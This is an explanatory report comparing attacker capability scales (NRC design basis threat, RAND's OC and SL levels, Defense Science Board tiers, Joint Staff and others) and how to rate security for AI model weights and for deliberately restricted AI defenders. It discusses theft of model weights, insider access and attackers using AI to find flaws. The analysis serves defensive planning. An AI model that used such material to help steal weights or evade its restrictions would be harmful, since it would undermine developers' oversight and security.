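# Threat-actor capability tiers and the rating of restricted AI defenders

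## What it means to rate a defence against an adversary tier

Threat-actor capability tiers rank the people and organisations that may carry out an attack by what they are able to do. A typical ranking starts with amateurs, moves up through criminal groups and insiders (people who attack using access the organisation gave them), and ends with the best-funded state programmes. Security planners use these rankings because nobody can prepare for every attacker. They pick the strongest attacker the defence has to stop, build to that standard, and either accept the risk from anyone stronger or hand it to somebody else.

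A rating is a claim that a defence will probably stop attackers of a chosen tier. Planners have long made such claims about fences, guards and computer networks. They now also have to rate AI systems that do part of the guarding, which is complicated because developers often limit those systems on purpose so that nobody can use them to attack. The nuclear industry has worked for decades on what a rating must contain, which is useful to understand before asking how high a limited AI defender can rate.

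### The design basis threat

A nuclear plant's security system has to defeat the attackers described in a written "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, has had one in its regulations since 1979 and revises it when the threats change, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. After the attacks of September 2001, the commission added coordinated groups of attackers, suicide attacks and cyber threats.

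The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a general method in 2021 in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. Government bodies collect intelligence, discard what is not credible, and describe the attackers that remain. The agency's model form has blanks for the number of attackers, their funding, their weapons and explosives, and whether they are willing to die. The form also covers inside help, the ability to write malware rather than just use standard tools, and the ability to tamper with suppliers. The plant operator then turns the completed form into attack scenarios, with likely routes, the time each barrier should hold, and the chance that the sensors detect something. An engineer can use these scenarios to test the design, which fails if the barriers hold for less time than the guards need to arrive.

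The US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in its July 2026 text, covers an assault by well-trained attackers with military skills who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to target. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. They may come as one group through one entrance or as several groups through several entrances. An insider may pass them information, disable the alarms or join the fighting. The regulation also covers an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and on water, and a cyber attack.

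The public text omits the number of attackers and any detail about cyber attacks. The IAEA advises states to treat a finished design basis threat as sensitive information, probably because an attacker who knew that a plant had prepared for a certain number would bring more. This secrecy means outsiders can see what sort of attacker the plant must stop but cannot check whether it would. The missing cyber detail matters more for AI. The entry reads only "A cyber attack" and does not specify the attackers' skill, tools or time, so it sets no capability tier for digital attacks.

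The design basis threat also has an upper limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), section 50.13 of the regulations, does not require an applicant for a reactor licence to provide measures specifically to protect against attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The section extends the same exclusion to early site permits, standard reactor designs and related approvals.

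Section 73.1 classifies attackers by what they can do, and section 50.13 by who they are. A squad with military training, rifles and explosives fits the description in section 73.1 whoever sent it, and the guards have no way of finding out who did. The plant can leave out protection that it would need only against an enemy state, presumably missile defences most clearly. The IAEA's guidance is that the state should plan for threats beyond the design basis, with the operator assisting, so the operator's duty has a stated limit.

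### Capability, intent and the single operation

The IAEA characterises an adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities. Motivation is the reason for attacking, such as money, politics or a grudge. Intent is what the attacker means to do, such as steal material or sabotage a reactor. Capabilities cover numbers, organisation, skills, tools and access. Tiers rank adversaries by capability alone, so a foreign intelligence service belongs near the top even if it has no interest in attacking a particular company.

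Leaving intent out of a rating is sensible, because intent can change faster than a defence can. The IAEA warns that staff may develop an intention to do harm long after they were hired. Planners still need to consider intent when estimating how likely an attack from a given tier is, since a rating covers only what happens if one occurs.

An actor also differs from an operation, which is one attack effort against one target, with its own people, time and budget. The same intelligence service might give one target a week and another two years. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, therefore ranks operations in its study of how to protect AI models from theft. In its five bands, a top state's routine work falls in the fourth and its highest-priority work in the fifth. The question "Can this defence stop China?" is badly formed because the answer depends on how much effort China puts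 in.

RAND's study is about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) once someone has the weights.

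An attack vector is one distinct way of getting at a protected asset. RAND listed 38 for model weights, including password guessing, bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Several depend on a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor has not yet found or fixed, so the defender has no patch to install. An organisation can hire a red team, people who attack it with its permission, to find weak points before a real attacker does. Nuclear plants run similar tests, called "force-on-force" exercises, in which the guards face a mock assault.

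### Three scales that people confuse

The strength of an attacker, the strength of a defence and the skill of an AI model are separate measurements. Attacker and defence scales are easy to confuse because they often use the same numbers. RAND pairs its five bands of attacking operations with five security levels, and defines each level as one that can "likely thwart" operations of the matching band. The band describes an attacker, while the security level is a prediction, which may be wrong, that a defence would probably stop that attacker.

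The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a disputed rule proposed in June 2026, would keep the design basis threat but loosen the requirements for the defence. The commission would drop the fixed minimum of ten armed responders and let each plant work out its own number. Plants could also rely partly on outside police, or entirely with the commission's prior approval. The commission argues that plants would still have to show that they can defeat the design basis threat, and that fixed numbers only get in the way of sensible site-by-site design.

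The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, disagrees. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), UCS's director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, argues that local police have competing duties and too little training to replace a dedicated guard force. Both sides use the same written description of the attackers but disagree about whether a smaller defence would still defeat them. The public cannot tell who is right from that description because it omits the number of attackers.

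An AI model's skill is a separate measure of how well it does some task, such as finding flaws in a program. A model that finds flaws as well as a state hacker is not necessarily equal to a state attacker, because RAND bases its bands on funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure. A model can supply expertise and perhaps a good deal of labour, but it does not supply existing access, such as an agent who has worked in the target's data centre for three years.

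A high score on a hacking test is relevant evidence for a defender's rating, as it is for an attacker's tier, but it is not enough to establish either. RAND concluded that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation against the others, and it mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An AI model that found every flaw in a company's software would help enormously, but the cable would still work.

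### What makes an AI defender restricted

An AI defender is an AI system that does defensive work, for example by searching network records for signs of an intruder or by looking for flaws in its owner's software. A restricted AI defender is one whose skills, answers, permissions or independence somebody has deliberately limited for safety. The usual motive is that the same abilities would help an attacker. There are five kinds of restriction, and one system can have several at once:

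- Missing skills: the model never learned to do something, or its developer removed the ability. An email filter that recognises scam messages but cannot write a line of program code has this limit.
- Refusals: the model has the knowledge but its training leads it to decline. An ordinary chatbot will turn down a request for a working computer virus.
- Limited permissions: the operator decides what the system can see and change. A monitoring program might read every login record and have no means of locking an account.
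- Required human approval: the system prepares an action, and a person has to confirm it. A banking app works like this when it waits for the customer's thumbprint before sending money.
- Access limited to vetted users: the developer checks who is asking before opening the model to them, much as a pharmacist asks for a prescription. An access programme is a scheme of this type, which gives approved customers such as security firms a model with fewer restrictions than the public version.

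Of these limits, missing skills and refusals are properties of the model itself. Permissions and approval steps are set for each installation, so two companies running the same model can have quite different defenders. Vetting depends on the customer. A hospital that never applied to the access programme faces the full restriction, while an approved security firm is exempt from most of it. A thief who copies the weights is not bound by the permissions, approval steps or vetting.

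A rating against an adversary tier, such as criminal groups, should therefore apply to a whole defence with the AI model installed, under stated restrictions. Rating the model alone makes little sense. How much each restriction hinders the defender is disputed.

### What a complete rating must name

A complete rating specifies the asset, the tier, the probability of stopping an operation, the period, and the AI tools the attacker is assumed to have.

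Describing the asset includes defining what counts as failure, and changing that definition can change the result even if the defences stay the same. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal, a plant could choose to aim to keep any release of radioactive material below set dose values, rather than to prevent serious damage to the reactor core or sabotage of its spent fuel. Lyman says that this would mean accepting disasters worse than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The same attack on the same plant could therefore fail under one definition and succeed under the other. An AI company would likewise need separate ratings for keeping its weights from being copied and for keeping its service running.

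The tier should refer to operations, for the reasons given above, and it should be clear who deals with anything stronger.

Probability is where existing schemes are vaguest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has asked for "high assurance" in its guidance and for "reasonable assurance" in the 2026 proposal, and RAND writes "likely". None of these is a number. The difference matters because, as RAND points out, the chance that at least one operation succeeds goes up with the number of attempts. If each operation has probability $p$ of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $n$ operations gets through is

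$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A rating that gives the odds for one operation is of little use to an owner who doesn't know roughly how many operations to expect. A defence that stops nine operations out of ten has about a 65% chance of failing at least once against ten. This figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. The chance of failure is higher if an attacker learns from each failed attempt, and lower if a run of attackers all try the same blocked route.

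Another reason to state a period is that attackers change. The IAEA suggests reviewing threat descriptions every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if something significant happens. That schedule was written for threats such as armed groups and malware, and may well be too slow for AI.

The rating should include the attacker's AI tools because they can change what a tier can do. The IAEA's form already has a line for software tools, and AI could be listed there. RAND's estimates of what each band can do describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND cautions that this might change substantially. If a criminal group can rent a model that does work that once took a team of specialists, the "criminal group" tier is more capable than it was when the defence was rated.

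A complete rating for an AI company might read: "Over the next twelve months, this installation will stop at least 95 in 100 operations by professional criminal groups that try to copy our model weights, provided that the attackers use only AI models that anyone can buy or download." The numbers are invented, but a critic could test or dispute each part. If the criminals instead had a model as skilled as the defender's, with none of its restrictions, the company would need new evidence for the figure of 95, even though its own defences had not changed.

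## RAND's five levels of attacker capacity

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five operational capacity levels for attackers, OC1 to OC5. For each level, it describes an operation to compare others against, specifying its people, skill, time, budget, infrastructure (the servers, hacking tools and other equipment the attackers already have) and prior access to the target.

| Level | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access |
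|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | None |
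| OC3: insiders | No figure | Far less than the syndicates | No figure | Far less than the syndicates | No figure | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experienced in several fields, including hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and tapped communications | Not specified |
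| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of public knowledge in several fields | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades, plus the same state resources | State-level access built over decades |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these definitions unchanged and extends RAND's framework from model weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models.

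The top budget rises unevenly between levels, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Budget is a poor measure of a state's strength. At OC4, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which might barely cover their salaries. At RAND's illustrative price of $500,000 each, twenty flaws that let an attacker run code through the Chrome browser would use up the whole budget. States can work this cheaply because they have already paid for their tools and use them in many operations. A company that started from nothing and hired 100 hackers for $10 million would probably be much weaker than an OC4 attacker.

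### How to read the levels

The levels mark points on a continuum, so many real operations will fall between them. An operation with 300 people, two years and $50 million, for example, falls between OC4 and OC5. RAND's definitions cover operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described, so each row of the table describes the top of its level. On that reading, the operation exceeds OC4 and belongs in OC5. But RAND also advises readers to pick the category that fits best and then adjust their security for the differences, and the budget fits OC4 better, since $50 million is much closer to $10 million than to $1 billion. A planner could defend either choice, but OC5 is safer, because a company that had prepared for 100 people and $10 million would have little reason to expect to stop this operation.

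Attackers at each level can do everything that attackers at lower levels can. A state can also guess passwords, and will presumably try that before it uses rarer methods. A defence that catches a state's custom malware but lets in anyone with a stolen password therefore does not rate at OC4, or even at OC1.

A level's definition takes precedence over its title, because RAND offers the titles only as intuitive examples of who might belong. "Amateur attempts" includes work by experienced hackers if they are trying the same trick on thousands of websites to see where it works. A small country's intelligence service that gives ten people a few months and $500,000 is running an OC3 operation, unless its legal powers or tapped phone lines put the operation at a higher level.

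RAND ranks operations, so the same capable hacker group is at OC2 when it attacks many targets indiscriminately and at OC3 when it spends months on one. The level does not depend on whether the attack works. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the RAND study's lead author, who mentions a 15-year-old who hacked the US Department of Defense in 1999. Nevo thinks a teenager working alone would be unlikely to manage it today. If so, the defences have improved, but the attempt would still be at the bottom of the scale.

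### Routine and top-priority state operations

RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. That number is plausible given a *Washington Post* report, which RAND cites, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, although that count does not show how many were as large as OC4. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that OC4 is the most that most countries can manage but routine for a few. He said the strongest states choose quantity over quality in these operations. They want a result, such as a rival's commercial secrets, and do not much mind being caught.

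Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special operations units. OC5 operations are rare even for the strongest states, and cost must be part of the reason. One OC5 operation at the $1 billion limit would cost as much as a hundred OC4 operations at $10 million each. RAND puts the US Defense Department's 2020 budget for cyber operations at $3.7 billion or more, so a $1 billion operation would equal about a quarter of that year's budget, though a state would spread the spending over several years.

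The two levels also differ in what the attackers know. Nevo's example of knowledge years ahead of the public is differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that worked against most earlier encryption. Academic researchers found it in the late 1980s. IBM staff later revealed that they had known about it since the mid-1970s, and that the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, already knew about it when they brought it to the agency. In 1980, someone who tested an encryption system against every published attack could have wrongly judged it safe. An AI defender that has learned only from published attacks could make the same mistake.

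A company that interests a leading state should probably expect repeated OC4 attempts but may never face an OC5 operation. A company's location also matters, though the table doesn't include it. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that wants to stay hidden, but warns that companies have a significantly harder time in countries whose own intelligence services use state power to attack domestic targets.

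### The matching security levels

RAND hedges the definition of each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, though not always in the same way.

| Security level | Operations it should stop | How confident RAND is | How many of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | "Likely" | No qualifier |
| SL2 | OC2 | "Likely" | "Most" |
| SL3 | OC3 | "Likely" | No qualifier |
| SL4 | OC4 | "Likely" | "Most" |
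| SL5 | OC5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" | "Most" |

"Likely" is about whether the system does its job, and "most" is about how many attacks it has to stop to count as doing it. Like "likely", "most" has no number attached. Suppose an SL4 system stops 60% of OC4 operations, which is literally most of them. If a leading state aims five of its hundred or more yearly operations at the company, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

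$$1-0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

So a company could meet the SL4 definition and still expect to lose its model weights within the year. RAND surely hoped for better than 60%, but its wording allows that figure.

RAND probably omitted "most" at SL1 and SL3 by accident. OC3 has the most varied attackers of any level, so it would be odd for RAND to promise more against them than against the lone professionals of OC2.

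RAND hedges its definition of SL5 much more heavily, with good reason. It wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not currently possible, and some of the experts it interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. But its summary in the same chapter drops the hedge and describes an SL5 system as one that "is protected from" top-priority operations, a far stronger claim than the definition makes. A company that advertised "SL5 security" based on that summary would be promising more than RAND's definition does.

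Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company might reasonably protect its weights at security level 4 and its research know-how at level 2, if it thinks attackers want the weights more. The same OC4 team would then face a strong defence around the weights and a weak one around the know-how. Know-how is also harder to protect at any given level. Weights are large files on servers, but a valuable idea can leak in a conversation at a party, which an AI defender that watches the servers would not detect.

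RAND also publishes a list of security measures for each level, which it describes as estimated minimum requirements. A company can therefore implement every measure on a level's list and still not meet that level's definition.

### Where insiders fit

RAND puts insiders in OC3, beside criminal syndicates with ten professionals and a million dollars. A disgruntled employee usually has neither, but RAND groups the two because robust defence against each takes a comparable level of investment. The measures only partly overlap, so the SL3 list includes those needed against either group.

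Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a further reason, which is that both kinds of attacker can get past the first line of defence. The employee is already inside, and a good syndicate may have a zero-day that lets it in, so the company needs further barriers behind the first. Protection against insiders also helps against outsiders who have taken over an employee's laptop, since the company's systems cannot easily distinguish them from the employee.

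SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 can claim that it will likely stop most professional hackers making a moderate effort, but not that it will stop its own staff.

Access alone can raise an operation by two levels. If one person with a little security training and no initial access spends four days and $600 trying to copy a company's model weights, the operation is OC1. With a budget of $5,000, it would probably still be OC1, even though the money exceeds that level's limit, because someone with limited skill can't do much with it in four days. If the attacker were instead a senior member of the company's research team, with the same skill, four days and $600, the operation would be OC3.

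The researcher's access adds two levels to a weak operation, but one or none to a strong one. Ten experienced criminals with several months and $1 million are at OC3. If they bribe the same researcher, they combine a professional team with inside access, which is clearly more dangerous than either alone. Neither RAND's OC3 definition nor its OC4 definition fits them. OC3 describes outsiders without access and insiders without much else, and they lack the hundred colleagues and legal cover described in OC4. If each row is the top of its level, the operation has to move up to OC4. If the planner chooses the best fit, it probably stays at OC3.

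### Should access be a separate scale?

The alternative is to grade access separately and describe an operation as, for example, "OC1 resources with direct access to the weights". There are good arguments for this. RAND ranks insiders by how hard they are to stop and every other operation by what the attackers have, and these rankings can differ. The researcher with four days and $600 could not do most of what an OC2 professional can, such as break into a company where she doesn't work. RAND's rule that each level includes the capacities of those below it holds for OC3 as a group, but not for this researcher.

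The grouping also affects RAND's estimates of what each level can do. Each OC3 score represents whichever member of the group is best at that attack, so the OC3 column as a whole represents a composite attacker, with a syndicate's tools and an employee's access, that the OC3 definition doesn't describe.

Access depends on the target as much as on the attacker. If the company takes away the researcher's permission to reach the weights, her operation becomes weaker even though she hasn't changed. The company can also choose how many people have that permission, though it can't choose how many crime syndicates exist. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris's listeners to imagine 50 employees with full access to the weights, each of whom the chief executive is 98% sure would never steal them. The chance that none of them does is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds.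 The 98% is invented and the calculation assumes the employees act independently, but any similar figure would also give a substantial chance of a leak. Cutting the number of employees with access from 50 to 10 would reduce that chance to about 18%.

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has graded insiders by access. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in May 2025 and since replaced, set a security standard for protecting model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. The policy defined basic insiders as employees with no access to the systems that process the weights. The standard did not cover insiders working for a state or "sophisticated" insiders, defined as employees who had access to those systems or could request it, regardless of their hacking skill. The previous version had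 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision" to a footnote.

RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's standard covered the syndicates that RAND puts at the same level, but it did not cover this insider if she could request access to the systems that process the weights. An outsider who heard only that the company defends against "OC3-type attackers" would not have known that the standard excluded the employees best placed to copy the weights.

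State agents make the single scale even harder to apply. A well-resourced intelligence service can train an excellent job candidate, so that the company hires someone who is loyal to the attacker from the first day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address planted operatives at level 4, mainly by dividing the research into sealed compartments so that an operative sees only one part of it. They admit that such people are still difficult to detect, and that even the government-style vetting they add at level 5 is imperfect. Insiders therefore appear at more than one of RAND's levels, depending on who is behind them.

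The reasons for keeping the scale as it is are mostly practical. Five capacity levels and three grades of access would make fifteen combinations, each needing its own list of measures, and many of the lists would be nearly the same. RAND wanted a common vocabulary that companies and policymakers could use to match security to the danger of a model, and fifteen categories would make that much harder. A company that adopts all of SL3 also loses little from grouping syndicates and insiders together, since the list covers both.

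That defence works for a company buying its protection as a package, but not for rating one part of the package, such as an AI defender. An AI system that finds and repairs software flaws could make a syndicate's work much harder, but it would not stop a researcher who copies files with her own password. A system that monitors staff for unusual behaviour might catch her but miss the syndicate's zero-day. Calling either system "OC3-rated" would mislead the buyer. For AI defenders, at least, a claim about OC3 should specify whether it covers outsiders, insiders or both, and how much access the insiders have.

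Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants that can read most of a company's code, may reveal secrets to employees who aren't allowed to see them. An AI defender that could read every file to look for intruders would carry the same risk. Limiting what it can read might let some intruders go unnoticed, but it would also reduce what a dishonest employee could learn from it.

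## Other ways of ranking attackers, and where they disagree

RAND ranks an operation by what the attackers put into it, such as people, money and time. Other schemes rank attackers by how they get in, how much they want a particular target, or which government they work for. The same group can be at the bottom of one scale and in the middle of another, so saying that a defence stops "mid-tier attackers" means little unless you name the scale.

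### Known, discovered and created flaws

In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, ranks attackers mainly by the flaws they can use. Its six tiers form three pairs. Attackers in Tiers I and II use flaws that are already public, those in III and IV can discover new ones, and those in V and VI can create flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected.

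| Tier | What the attackers can do | The board's example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Use code, delivery methods and plans that other people developed | Malicious email from an unknown sender |
| II | Write their own tools for publicly known flaws | Malicious attachment that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Find and use unknown flaws, often to steal data and sell it | None |
| IV | Do the same in larger, well-funded teams, either criminal or state | Flame, a highly complex virus disclosed in 2012 |
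| V | Tamper with commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery (states only) | Altered hardware placed in a target's system |
| VI | Combine hacking with spies, bribery and physical access, in many operations at once (states only) | Soviet bugging of typewriters at American missions |

The Defense Science Board reported that states in its top two tiers can invest billions of dollars and several years in creating flaws. It also reported that attack kits sold for $40 to $4,000 and let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the owner had not fixed. The board's budgets are what an attacker must invest to reach a tier, whereas RAND's cover a single operation.

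The typewriter case shows why flaws that attackers create are hard to stop. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen altered IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced a support bar in each with a lookalike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans found out only because another country's intelligence service, which had faced a similar attack, tipped them off. Even then, the Defense Science Board recounts, about 25 engineers with X-ray equipment needed several months to find the device, and at first they debated whether the odd part was a Soviet bug or something IBM had added. Checking IBM's design could not have revealed the flaw, because the design was fine. An AI defender that searches a company's software for mistakes would have the same trouble with a chip swapped during shipping.

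The Defense Science Board thought well-run defences could stop Tiers I and II. For Tiers III and IV, it judged that the military had to plan for the consequences of a successful attack as well as fix known flaws. It considered a full defence against Tiers V and VI impossible, so the country would have to deter those attackers by threatening to retaliate. In practice, though, the Pentagon's own red teams "invariably" got into its networks with Tier I and II methods.

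Unlike RAND, the Defense Science Board mostly ranks actors, and it separates Tier VI from Tier V largely by how many operations a state can run at once. A Tier VI state will still use the simplest method that works, partly to hide among ordinary criminals, so blocking a scam email from such a state is evidence only that a defence can block scam emails. The board also warned that a state might lend its abilities to a criminal group that acts for it, in which case the group's usual tier would be too low.

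The difference between the scales matters more with AI. Suppose an amateur with $800 and four days rents an AI model that finds an unknown flaw in a company's software. The board's scale would put the amateur in Tier III because the attack uses a newly discovered flaw. RAND's would probably leave the operation at OC1 because the people, money and time have not changed. The Tier III label would exaggerate what the amateur could do after getting in, and the OC1 label would hide that fixing known flaws promptly, the usual protection against amateurs, no longer works.

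### Choosing an attacker for each system

The American military expects different systems to withstand different attackers. Under the Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022), officials who write requirements for a new system choose one of five "adversary threat tiers" for it. They also grade the system's mission, its dependence on computers and networks, and the harm if an attacker compromises it. The four grades produce a risk category from 1 to 5, which guides how many of ten protective attributes the system needs. The attributes include controlling access and recovering after an attack. A category 1 system should have one to three of the ten, and a category 4 system six to nine.

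A system's category can differ from the average of its scores. In one of the Joint Staff's examples, a strategic system scores 5 for mission, 5 for threat, 4 for harm and 2 for dependence, which averages 4, but it could still be in category 5. The guide allows several scoring methods and advises that "the process is more important than exactness". That is sensible for a planning meeting, but it means two competent teams could put the same system in different categories. The definition of the threat tier is also unclear. The tier is an estimate of the "most likely, greatest risk" the system will face, but the most likely attacker is often a criminal with a bought tool, while the greatest risk is often a foreign intelligence service.

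The Joint Staff's categories include unknown flaws (zero-days) at a lower level than the Defense Science Board's scale does. The Joint Staff expects attackers of a category 2 system to use both known and unknown flaws, although they have only limited planning ability and limited advanced skill. On the board's scale, attackers first use unknown flaws at Tier III, the lower tier of its middle pair. "Second tier" would therefore include attackers with zero-days under the Joint Staff's categories but not under the board's scale.

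The Pentagon also names specific attackers. SIGNAL's *Chasing a Moving Cyber Target*, a magazine article based partly on unclassified Pentagon documents, ranks Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR) first, Russia's military intelligence service (GRU) second, and China third. Steve Pitcher, a Pentagon analyst, told the magazine: "We can now say Russia; before, we had to wink." Names help designers, who can study how a particular service has attacked before. They are less useful for a rating because the SVR presumably runs cheap operations as well as expensive ones. The Joint Staff describes the countries in its table as examples of capability levels and tells planners to check with their intelligence representatives.

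The Joint Staff also defines success differently from RAND. It considers a weapon survivable if the weapon can finish its mission, or return to base and recover, even after an attacker has got in. This standard is reasonable for an aircraft but poor for model weights, because an AI company can't retrieve a stolen copy by restoring its servers.

### Intent, targeting and skill

SP 800-30, the risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scores attackers' intent and targeting as well as their capability, each separately from very low to very high. Targeting means how persistently the attacker goes after a particular organisation.

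RAND's levels mix capability with targeting to some extent, because the same hackers can move up a level by concentrating on one company. NIST scores the two separately, which is better for estimating how likely an attack is. For example, an AI company that releases a famous model may attract far more interest from foreign states within a week, even though those states have not become more capable.

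Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format in which organisations exchange information about attackers, includes another scale, which covers only skill. Its seven grades of sophistication are none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. A company that learns it faces an "expert" group would still need to find out how many members the group has. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that STIX's fields are mainly labels for sharing intelligence, not a scale for designing tests.

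The certification standards Common Criteria and IEC 62443 also have their own attacker levels, and the UK AI Security Institute grades hacking tasks by the skill they require.

### Six scores instead of one

Zhang thinks a single label hides too much. His subject is how AI developers should test a model for misuse before release, especially an "open-weight" model, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall. He argues that developers should first describe the attacker they have in mind, with a separate score for each of six attributes:

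- Technical sophistication is skill with AI models. It runs from typing requests into a chatbot to altering a model's weights and inventing new methods.
- Domain knowledge is what the attackers already know about hacking, biology or another harmful field.
- Organisation runs from one to four people who do everything themselves to an institution with 100 or more members.
- Infrastructure runs from resources that anyone can get to large permanent facilities. It has four tiers, and the other attributes have five.
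- Money has cut-offs at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million.
- Time horizon has cut-offs at one day, one week, one month and six months.

The money tiers have the best evidence. Zhang drew on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. He estimates that the attacks of September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and that the nerve gas programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, cost about $69 million. He treats the top tier as preliminary because there is little data on expensive operations.

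The time tiers are weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang used records of how long terrorists had planned. For cyber attacks, he used "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is inside a network before somebody notices, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. He acknowledges that the two figures measure different phases of an operation. Dwell time also depends on the defender. If companies installed AI systems that caught intruders in two days, attackers would look less patient on this measure even if they hadn't changed.

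The six attributes separate weak attackers more finely than RAND's levels do, and strong attackers less finely. A plot that lasts an afternoon and one that lasts five days are in different time tiers, though RAND would probably call both OC1. But an OC4 operation that lasts a year and an OC5 operation that lasts several years are both in the top tier for time and infrastructure, so money and knowledge are the main attributes that separate them. This is understandable in a scheme designed to cover terrorists and criminals as well as states, but it would make the scheme a poor tool for deciding whether a defence had reached SL4 or SL5.

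### How AI developers describe attackers

To show that the problem is real, Zhang collected the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026 and copied out every description of people who might misuse a model for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The AI company Magic describes a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft describes a "low-to-medium skilled actor", and OpenAI mentions "professional hackers". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe anyone in either area.

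Magic's description is the most useful of these because a tester could give a talented student the same time and budget and see what happened, whereas two testers might disagree completely about who counts as low-to-medium skilled. But Magic's student is hard to place on RAND's scale. One person with a student's skill suggests OC1, while three months and $1 million suggest OC3. A planner who chose either level would need to note the attributes that did not fit.

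In biology, developers mostly separate novices from trained teams. Anthropic's policy, as Zhang quotes it, refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. For new kinds of weapon, the policy's concern is "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". An August report on biological attacks that use AI (RAND, 2026) recommends different defences for different actors. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources or little expertise. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, so it may be more effective to raise the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. The Defense Science Board likewise relied on deterrence against its top tiers. In both fields, a defence that blocks access could deserve a good rating against novices, while a state could require a different kind of defence.

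### One operation on three scales

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They have bought attack tools and rented equipment, know little about the target, and plan to finish within a week. The table classifies them and then changes one detail at a time. Zhang scored the original group himself. The other entries come from applying each scheme's definitions, since neither RAND nor the Defense Science Board has classified this group.

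| Operation | RAND | Defense Science Board | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five criminals with bought tools, up to a week, and $50,000 to $1 million | OC3 for people and money, but closer to OC1 for time and skill | Tier I, because other people wrote the tools | 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2, in the order listed above |
| The same group also buys a zero-day | OC3 | Tier I or III | No change |
| The same group continues for four months | OC3, with a better fit | No change | Time rises from 2 to 4 |
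| The same group bribes an employee for access | OC3, or OC4 on a strict reading | Unclear: bribery is a Tier VI method, but Tier VI is only for states | No change |

The original group is in the middle of RAND's scale and at the bottom of the board's. If an AI email filter blocked the group's bought tools, the seller could truthfully advertise that the filter had stopped an OC3 operation, although it had stopped only a Tier I method. Buyers would benefit from asking for both labels.

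The group that bought the zero-day only partly fits the Defense Science Board's Tier I, which is for people who rely on other people's code and use known flaws. The group still relies on other people's code, but it no longer uses known flaws. The board wrote as though anyone using a new flaw would be skilled enough to find one. RAND's money-based level fits the purchase better, since $500,000 for a browser flaw is within an OC3 budget.

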